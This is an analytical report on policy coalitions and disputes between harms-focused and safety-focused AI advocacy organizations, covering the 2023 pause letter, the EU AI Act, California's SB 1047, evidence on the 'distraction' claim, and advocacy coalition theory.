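# Policy Coalitions Between Harms-Focused and Safety-Focused AI Organizations

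## The two kinds of organization and how their dispute began

Two kinds of nonprofit organization press governments to regulate artificial intelligence. Harms-focused organizations work on the ways AI systems already harm people and their rights, such as discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy, exploitation of workers and harm to children. Safety-focused organizations work on catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. These risks include mass casualties, enormous economic damage, and people losing control of the systems they have built. Since 2023, the two kinds of organization have worked together on some policies in the United States and split over others. Both want AI companies to answer to someone outside the company, but they disagree about which dangers legislators should prioritize and often distrust each other.

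The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a harms-focused organization. DAIR publishes research on refugees whose exploited labor feeds AI systems, and on how workplace monitoring lets corporations such as Amazon withhold wages. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, urges campaigners to treat AI as a fight over power and to speak to working people's economic interests. AlgorithmWatch does similar work in Europe. TechEquity, a Californian group, wants developers, vendors and deployers to bear the burden of proving that their tools do no harm. It also wants people to have a say over systems that decide their access to jobs, housing and health care, according to principles quoted in *SB 1047*, an analysis of a state AI bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). These groups mostly ask government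 to give enforceable rights to people affected by AI systems and to impose duties on whoever builds or uses them.

The safety-focused organizations include the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, and The Future Society. They want government regulation to start earlier, while a model is being developed. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that later divided Californian civil society, is typical of what they ask for, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. Under the version the committee analyzed, a developer spending more than $100 million on computing power to train a model would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and, from 2028, pass an outside audit.

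Many groups fit neither description. Public Citizen, a consumer organization, worries about a handful of giant companies gathering economic, political and cultural power, a concern similar to AI Now's. It also wants government to be able to block products that prove unsafe and require companies to test before release, which is closer to the Center for AI Safety's position. Labor unions care about workplace surveillance and about automation on a scale that so far exists only in forecasts. Child-safety groups deal with injuries that have already happened, but the products they complain about run on the same general-purpose models that worry the safety-focused groups. Organizations also move between the two kinds of concern. In March 2026 FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps, including a training curriculum for crisis counselors.

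The separation is easier to measure among researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, the two fields behind these organizations. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. About 95 percent did not engage with the other field at all. Only 32 papers attacked it outright, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Fifty-nine tried to bridge the gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, similarly shows that researchers cluster within their own field and that few dependable links join the two. A paper's lack of engagement is weak evidence of hostility, since someone measuring bias in credit scores has no particular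 reason to discuss extinction. But it does suggest that many people on the two sides had little practice arguing with each other when they met in public in 2023.

### The pause letter, the reply and the extinction statement

The quarrel became public with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, an auditing system, and liability for harm that AI causes. Its warnings went well beyond these policies. The institute asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one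 day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization.

The first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The title refers to programs that string words together without understanding the context. The paper's four authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disliked the association and responded on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

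Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accepted some of FLI's proposals, including watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such questions, adding that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either. But they objected to how FLI framed the problem. They argued that AI systems already harm identifiable people while specific companies profit. Those harmed include artists whose work the companies take, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, and migrants who face automated border controls. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds makes the products look more capable than they are and shifts responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. They said it also presents the race between companies as inevitable, when it is a series of decisions that people make for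 profit. They traced this framing to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to people in the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate, Tech Policy Press reported. Mitchell made the moral complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." FLI's ties to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left it, added to the suspicion. Musk signed the letter, and the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, denied that Musk had any role in drafting the letter, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts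 slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The reply by Gebru and her co-authors was unfair in saying that FLI had addressed none of the harms now under way. They counted synthetic media and concentrated power among those harms, and FLI had asked about propaganda and unelected tech leaders. They were right about the other harms, because the letter contains nothing about discrimination, exploited data workers or the taking of other people's work. FLI filled the gap the same day with its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which listed discrimination, harm to labor and environmental damage as deeply concerning, and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive" challenges.

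The two texts propose surprisingly similar policies, but for different reasons. Both call for labels on synthetic media and liability for harm. FLI wanted outside audits, while Gebru and her colleagues wanted a legal duty to disclose training data and model architectures.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety made the safety-focused case in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signers came from the other side of the supposed divide, such as Marian Croak, who ran Google's center for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 2026 study of the two fields. The statement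 contains no policy demands, so a chief executive could sign it without giving anything up. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the center added that the world must also deal with AI's existing harms.

The critics thought the executives' signatures made matters worse. That August, Bender and DAIR's Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Bender's view had not changed by May 2026, when she dismissed the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Researchers have since tested whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms.

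Neither FLI nor the Center for AI Safety attacked its critics in return, so their complaint about the other side has to be inferred from how they defended themselves. The complaint is serious, because a government that acts only on documented injuries acts after the harm is done. With a biased hiring tool, acting late is bad but workable, since a court can award damages and the company can fix the tool. With an engineered pandemic or a system beyond human control, there may be no second chance. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed out that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19 either. The critics were also making a forecast when they called powerful AI imaginary, and everyone would suffer if that forecast was wrong. FLI admitted in its FAQ that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would come, but its critics made no similar admission in their reply.

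The two complaints are compatible, because a company can exaggerate what its product does today and still be building something dangerous. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work FLI had cited, took roughly this middle position. She agreed with parts of the letter but objected to the use of her research, and told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

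### Agreement over the EU AI Act

In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, harms-focused researchers ran their own campaign, which many safety-focused people joined. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which sets duties for an AI system according to its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer would have escaped most of the duties under the European Commission's original draft. The Council, which represents the member governments, proposed to cover such developers but exempt those that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

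Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU’s AI Act*, argued against both. They wrote that bias and memorized private data get into a model while the developer is building it, and that a company that buys access later can neither inspect the training data nor remove the fault. They argued that the law should therefore apply to the original developer and throughout the product's life, and that developers should not be able to escape this duty with a standard disclaimer. They also warned that narrow tests would turn evaluation into box-ticking. The AI Now Institute named its own Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West among the leaders of the effort. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals joined the lead authors.

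The signatories include Hendrycks, who publicly defended the pause letter, and Gebru and Narayanan, who had attacked it. Six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI also signed, as did four from The Future Society and staff of two other groups close to the safety side, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. All of them signed as individuals. Nine institutions signed, including DAIR, AI Now, Mozilla, AlgorithmWatch and Data & Society, and none of the nine is safety-focused. Neither FLI nor any member of its staff signed.

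FLI wanted much the same law. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked EU negotiators that July to put duties on all providers of general-purpose AI and to close the disclaimer loophole. Their reasons included discrimination and the cheap development of chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They went further than the April brief by asking that an outside body assess each provider and that providers check who their customers are and how those customers use the model. The two sides made the same central demand for partly different reasons, but each had concluded that the faults it feared arise in development, where only the developer can deal with them. The documents give no sign that the two sides planned this together.

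### How groups act jointly, and what each method proves

The EU brief is a sign-on document, which a few people write and others add their names to. This form of joint action takes the least effort and is the easiest to misread. FLI says that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with a few experts and heads of AI organizations, and that the other signatories learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and heard from 37 people. Few of those they interviewed agreed with most of the letter, and almost none seriously expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one respondent had not read all of it. The study was a student project with a small, self-selected sample, but it is enough to show that people may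 sign a text without agreeing with it. Pranksters also signed the pause letter as Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, before FLI tightened its checks.

A shared signature also doesn't show coordination, since two groups can sign the same letter without talking to each other. A missing signature shows even less, because a group may not have been asked, may have missed the deadline, may need board approval for every statement, or may prefer to publish its own. Anyone who read FLI's absence from the April brief as opposition would have been wrong by July.

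A registered position is firmer. In California, an organization writes to the committee that is about to hear a bill, and the committee's staff list it as a supporter or an opponent in a public analysis. A group can also register as "support if amended", which means it will support the bill only if the legislator makes particular changes. Each position applies to the bill's text on that date, and bills change often, so a supporter in June may be an opponent in August. It also matters where in the analysis a name appears. In discussing SB 1047, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted TechEquity's principles at length as an argument for regulating AI, but that does not mean TechEquity supported the bill.

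Sponsoring a bill takes far more work. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organization that helps write and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047, and its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that had already written a joint letter with FLI on present and future harms. Co-sponsors have to agree on a text and defend it through months of amendments, so co-sponsorship is good evidence of actual cooperation, although each organization may have its own reasons for wanting the bill.

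Allies also lobby together more quietly, visiting legislators as a group, dividing up the offices to call, and exchanging drafts. This can be the closest form of cooperation, but it is also the least documented, because lobbying disclosures generally list clients, payments and bills rather than who else attended the meetings. Most of what outsiders learn comes from the participants, who may have reasons to make an alliance sound closer or looser than it was.

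## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Bender, Hanna and other critics of the 2023 letters argued that warnings of extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. If they are right, harms-focused organizations lose attention whenever safety-focused ones succeed, and have little reason to help them. The argument is older than the letters. Baum (2016) quotes the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford calling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the same argument as the critics in the dispute over California's SB 1047.

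Some safety advocates gave the critics grounds for suspicion. When Democracy Now! asked Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", as Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?*. But someone can rank one danger above another without taking anything away from work on the lesser one. The distraction claim needs all of these steps:

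1. The public, legislators and funders can attend to only so many problems with AI at once.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take up some of that attention.
3. Without the warnings, that attention would have gone to present harms.
4. With less attention, present harms get less action.

Few people dispute that attention is limited or that warnings of catastrophe have attracted plenty of it, but it is much less clear that present harms would otherwise have received that attention. The warnings may draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or bring in people who then notice the present harms too.

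*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out a more elaborate version of the argument, in which the warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, help companies steer debate toward the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the paper asks whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. It is more useful for identifying what the critics would have to prove than for refuting them, because it relies on a handful of examples and Uuk works at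 FLI.

The claim can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that research on them gets less money.

### Public concern

The public's concern is the easiest of these to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

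Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the February study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the May study, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the June study, they answered all three questions.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim were true, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

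| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the impact rating in May fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. In June, with a larger sample, the same rating rose slightly. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

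The study is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, while the distraction claim is about what happens when people have to choose. They also answered after reading one set of headlines, not months of news coverage. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

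Warnings of extinction may also be too weak a message to draw much attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them, while jobs and children were the strongest.

### Legislators' time

Unlike survey participants, legislatures have to choose which concerns to take up, because a committee has time for a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how warnings of catastrophe affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

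The time American states spend on AI has grown so fast that one concern need not have displaced another. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Present harms received substantial attention as legislative activity grew. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation that year, with more than 100 bills, and fourteen states passed laws on them or on similar products. The counts can't show how many more laws on present harms states would have passed without the warnings, but they make a serious shortage of attention seem unlikely.

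State committees' reports on AI rarely mention catastrophe. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that 61 percent mention discrimination. None discusses AI systems pursuing their own goals against human ones, a risk mentioned in 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison. Only 13 or 16 percent of the reports (the paper gives both figures) mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Warnings missing from these reports can hardly have crowded out other topics in them, though the committees only advise legislators and don't make law.

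Congress paid more attention to the warnings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach agrees with the critics that senators neglected present harms, but blames promises that AI will cure diseases, the belief that nobody can stop it, and appeals to national competition. Catastrophe is not among these dominant themes. However, Leach was looking for ideas that favor the industry, so the analysis may have given the warnings less weight. All three witnesses at one hearing, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had publicly warned of catastrophe. One other hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes.

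Swoboda and colleagues point out that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while signing bills on deepfakes, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The order is a fair counterexample to the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms, but the veto is a weaker one because legislators had already spent months on the bill.

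The critics have a better case outside legislatures. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risk, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge. Leading AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that oblige a company to act. Silva and Oduro note that these typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most don't oblige a company to act on racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. A company that follows a typical framework may have to delay a model that helps people make pathogens, but not one that disadvantages Black job applicants. This difference is real, but it is distraction only if the companies would otherwise have made binding promises about discrimination, and Silva and Oduro offer no evidence that they would.

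### Research money and research papers

There is little evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe have diverted funding from present harms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sampled grants made between 2018 and 2022 by the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of annual AI funding went to "trustworthy AI", a category that includes fairness, privacy, interpretability and robustness. Robustness alone, meaning how reliably a system works in unfamiliar conditions, received about 6 percent. Fairness was therefore receiving a small share before the 2023 warnings, and nobody can say whether that share fell afterward without comparable figures for later years.

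Published papers are a rough measure of attention. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and remained at roughly 5 to 7 percent of the total. These figures show safety overtaking a field that was itself growing, although Silva and Oduro believe that safety has overshadowed ethics. The best evidence for displacement comes from the seven technical conferences, where the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025 while the safety share reached 6.4 percent.

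Even there, warnings of catastrophe may not be the cause. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find their faults, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 were about controlling AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The spread of language models, rather than the warnings, could explain most of this growth. The figures also don't support the idea that safety research helps harms-focused work, because only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

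The two fields might also compete for researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

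About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, safety or ethics. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were linked by a chain of five or fewer shared papers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels, that share was 21.5 percent, so the separation is real but moderate.

They also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so the divide between the fields adds only a little to this concentration. Most of it comes from a few prolific authors who connect everyone, as they would in any such network.

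None of this shows whether safety research grew by recruiting people from ethics. Just over half of the authors in the map count as mixed, a label that covers people who moved from ethics to safety as well as people who work on both.

### Whether the two kinds of risk are separate

The distraction claim treats present harms and catastrophes as separate problems, which several researchers dispute. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that the issues are connected in many ways, and that people who work on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. That is a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't refute the claim, because connected problems can still compete for attention.

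*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) objects to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because each combines several distinctions. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists timescale, the capabilities of the systems, and deeper disagreements about values and facts. The labels fail in ordinary cases. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use next year's model to make a weapon is worried about a catastrophe that could happen soon, while a researcher studying how biased lending widens racial inequality over decades is working on a present harm with long-term effects. This weakens the complaint that attention to catastrophe is attention to the far future, though legislators with time for only one bill would still have to choose between preventing such weapons and addressing biased lending.

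Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). AI catastrophe is usually pictured as decisive, with a superintelligent system killing humanity or destroying its future in one event. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative type, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, build up past a critical threshold. For example, disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power might weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's systems could worsen existential threats from other sources, much as Dori-Hacohen told Reuters.

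If Kasirzadeh is right, work against disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe, so the two goals don't compete there. But the argument fits some harms better than others. A biased tenant-screening tool, for example, can leave people homeless without bringing society any closer to collapse. Harms-focused organizations may also dislike the suggestion that discrimination matters because of what it might lead to.

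Experts' worries don't divide neatly into present harms and catastrophic risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), the centralization of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent).

Some conflicts remain over particular policies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias and toxic material from training data may be a priority for people worried about present harms but useless against existential risk. A rule that companies must test models before release is easier for both sides to support, because the tests can cover both discrimination and weapons. They could support it without agreeing on which tests matter more, the kind of arrangement that *Bridging the gap* calls an incompletely theorized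 agreement.

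## What advocacy coalition theory predicts about alliances

Harms-focused and safety-focused organizations can support a testing rule for different reasons, but their agreement might end the first time they argue over what the tests should cover. Political scientists have long studied when such alliances last. One widely used theory is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. It explains policy mainly by what people believe, so it suits a dispute that began over beliefs.

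### The parts of the framework

The framework's unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory, and the people and organizations that try to influence policy on that topic there. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) includes officials, companies, nonprofits, scientists and journalists among these participants. Subsystems overlap, and some sit inside others. For example, California's AI policy is part of American AI policy and overlaps with the state's employment law.

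Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assumed that people filter information through beliefs on three levels because they can't absorb everything relevant to a decision. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. Policy core beliefs are basic views about one policy area, including how serious the problem is, what causes it and who should act. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as a reporting deadline or the size of a fine, and people give them up most easily.

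An advocacy coalition consists of people or organizations that share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a significant degree. Sabatier's original definition, which the textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes, requires them to coordinate over time. Coordination is weak when groups exchange information or adjust their own plans to a shared goal, and signing a finished letter is weak coordination at best. Coordination is strong when groups write a plan together and carry it out, as when they co-sponsor a bill in California.

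People in a heated dispute tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, a bias that Sabatier called the devil shift. According to the framework, this happens because people remember losses better than gains. The devil shift holds coalitions together, because members who overestimate an opponent also overestimate the danger of doing nothing. It could divide or unite harms-focused and safety-focused organizations. When Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism a dangerous ideology, they were treating part of the safety side as the opponent. If both sides come to see AI companies as the greater threat, the bias should unite them.

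Policy brokers are people who mainly want to limit conflict and reach a reasonable compromise. They can work for any kind of organization, so researchers have to identify them by what they do. A group that connects two camps while promoting its own bill isn't a broker in this strict sense, because it also wants that bill to pass.

The framework describes four routes to major policy change: events outside the subsystem, such as an election; events inside it, such as an accident; learning, when people revise their beliefs after experience; and negotiation between opposing coalitions. None guarantees change, since somebody still has to exploit the opportunity. Coalitions learn from each other most readily when conflict is moderate, a respected professional forum brings them together, and they have accepted data to argue about. Disputes about bias in hiring tools meet the last condition much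 better than disputes about human extinction.

Negotiation depends above all on what Weible and Nohrstedt call a hurting stalemate, in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to pursue their aims. American groups that fail in Congress have often been able to try a state legislature instead. A federal law overriding state AI laws would remove that option for both harms-focused and safety-focused organizations.

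### Two organizations on the three levels

The table shows how the levels apply to the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI Safety, based on their public positions. The deep core beliefs are inferences from those positions, since organizations usually don't state values at that level.

| Level of belief | AI Now Institute | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Working people should have power over decisions that shape their lives | The survival of humanity matters enormously |
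| Policy core: the most serious problem | Material harms that are already happening | Human extinction, though existing harms also need attention |
| Policy core: its cause | Corporate control of AI | Very capable models without adequate safeguards |
| Policy core: who should act | Government, by passing laws and enforcing those it has | Government, by putting duties on developers before and during training |
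| Secondary | Duties on the original developer throughout a product's life, with no escape by disclaimer | A safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits |

The two sides' secondary beliefs are compatible. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, signed the 2023 brief on the EU AI Act, which contains the demands listed in AI Now's column. The sides disagree about which problem is most serious. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* repeats the claim that the safety side's concerns are a distraction. That is a policy core belief about the safety side, so a shared interest in audits won't remove it.

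The same text criticizes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor of SB 1047, similarly told The Guardian that people are outraged when tech giants resist simple measures against catastrophe. So people on both sides already resent the same companies for resisting regulation.

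The framework's prediction depends on how researchers classify the belief that government should regulate AI developers. If it is a policy core belief, the two organizations share part of what a lasting alliance needs. If it is only a preference for one policy tool, they share nothing above the secondary level and should soon part. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers often struggle to draw this distinction. Anyone who draws it after seeing how an alliance turned out can make the theory fit any result.

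Under the definition given earlier, the question of who should act is part of the policy core. AI Now and the center therefore broadly agree on one of the three policy core questions and disagree on the other two. Their cooperation should be strongest on whether anyone outside the companies may regulate them at all, and weakest when a law must prioritize one danger over another.

### Predictions for AI policy

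Advocacy coalition theory predicts that organizations with shared policy core beliefs will form lasting alliances. Its first hypothesis is that in a major dispute over such beliefs, the lineup of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for about a decade. If this holds for AI, most organizations that took the same side on SB 1047 in 2024 should also do so on later bills, and frequent switching would count against the theory. The public quarrel began only in 2023, so nobody can test the ten-year claim before about 2033. Researchers can already run a weaker test by comparing the lineups on successive bills.

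The theory predicts that alliances based only on agreement about secondary matters will be brief, because people abandon secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core. If so, negotiators will give way on spending thresholds and deadlines long before they concede that they ranked the dangers wrongly, and an alliance built on such details will end soon after the bill passes or fails. Years of close cooperation between groups that still disagree about which dangers matter most and what causes them would be evidence against this prediction.

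Evidence from other fields supports the first prediction better than the second. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, analyzed organizations' testimony about car pollution from 1963 to 1989. Coalitions remained relatively stable through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980. But the study found little evidence that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones. If views on details last as long as views on fundamentals, an alliance built on agreement about details may last too. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the wider evidence on coalition membership as mixed, with some studies finding stability and others defection.

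A common opponent should make it easier to join an alliance, since each group expects to lose more by staying out. Groups that had kept apart should start working together when something threatens them both, and cooperate less once the threat recedes. The threat explains less of the alliance if the groups were already cooperating closely before it appeared. If they fight the same opponent in separate campaigns, having a common opponent was not enough to bring them into an alliance.

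Trust between organizations should grow as they work together repeatedly. This prediction comes more from research on new policy fields than from the original framework, although Sabatier and Weible later included trust among nine conditions that help opposing coalitions negotiate. *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) cites earlier work in which past collaboration, shared deep core beliefs and cues from influential actors and scientists give a new field its structure. The same pairs of organizations should then move from weak to strong coordination, perhaps signing each other's letters first and drafting bills together later. The order of these steps matters as evidence, because groups that trusted each other from the start will also have worked together often.

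Another hypothesis in the framework is that leaders of groups people join for a cause are less free to depart from the official line than leaders of groups that serve their members' material interests. Leaders of both harms-focused and safety-focused nonprofits should therefore find compromise harder than a trade association leader, for example, would.

### How a young policy field differs

Most of these hypotheses come from established fields such as air pollution and water, where people know who their allies are. Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, point out that people in new fields are often unsure of one another's beliefs and have difficulty telling allies from opponents.

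Ingold and Fischer later tested the framework with other colleagues in three young Swiss policy fields: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organizations), food waste (47) and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs (37). Their survey measured policy core beliefs by asking each organization to rate the importance of goals such as economic efficiency and public health, and secondary beliefs by asking it to rate particular policy instruments. Each organization also named the organizations it strongly coordinated with. For each field, the researchers sorted the organizations into two clusters by policy core beliefs and again by secondary beliefs. They then calculated the share of possible working relationships that existed within and between clusters.

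The two ways of sorting gave very different results. In the fracking case, six green and left-wing organizations formed the smaller policy core cluster. Four other organizations, all opponents of a fracking ban, formed the smaller secondary cluster. Among these four, 58 percent of the possible working relationships existed, the highest share in the study. On food waste, members of the smaller policy core cluster coordinated less with each other (17 percent) than with members of the larger one (25 percent).

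Ingold and colleagues conclude that in young fields, agreement about instruments can shape cooperation at least as much as policy core beliefs do. But policy core beliefs still mattered somewhat, since organizations in the fracking and drug-resistance cases coordinated at least as much within policy core clusters as across them. With so few organizations, some of the differences could also be due to chance. Ingold and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that like-minded groups seek each other out more in adversarial fields than in collaborative ones, so American AI policy may fit the framework better than Swiss food waste policy does.

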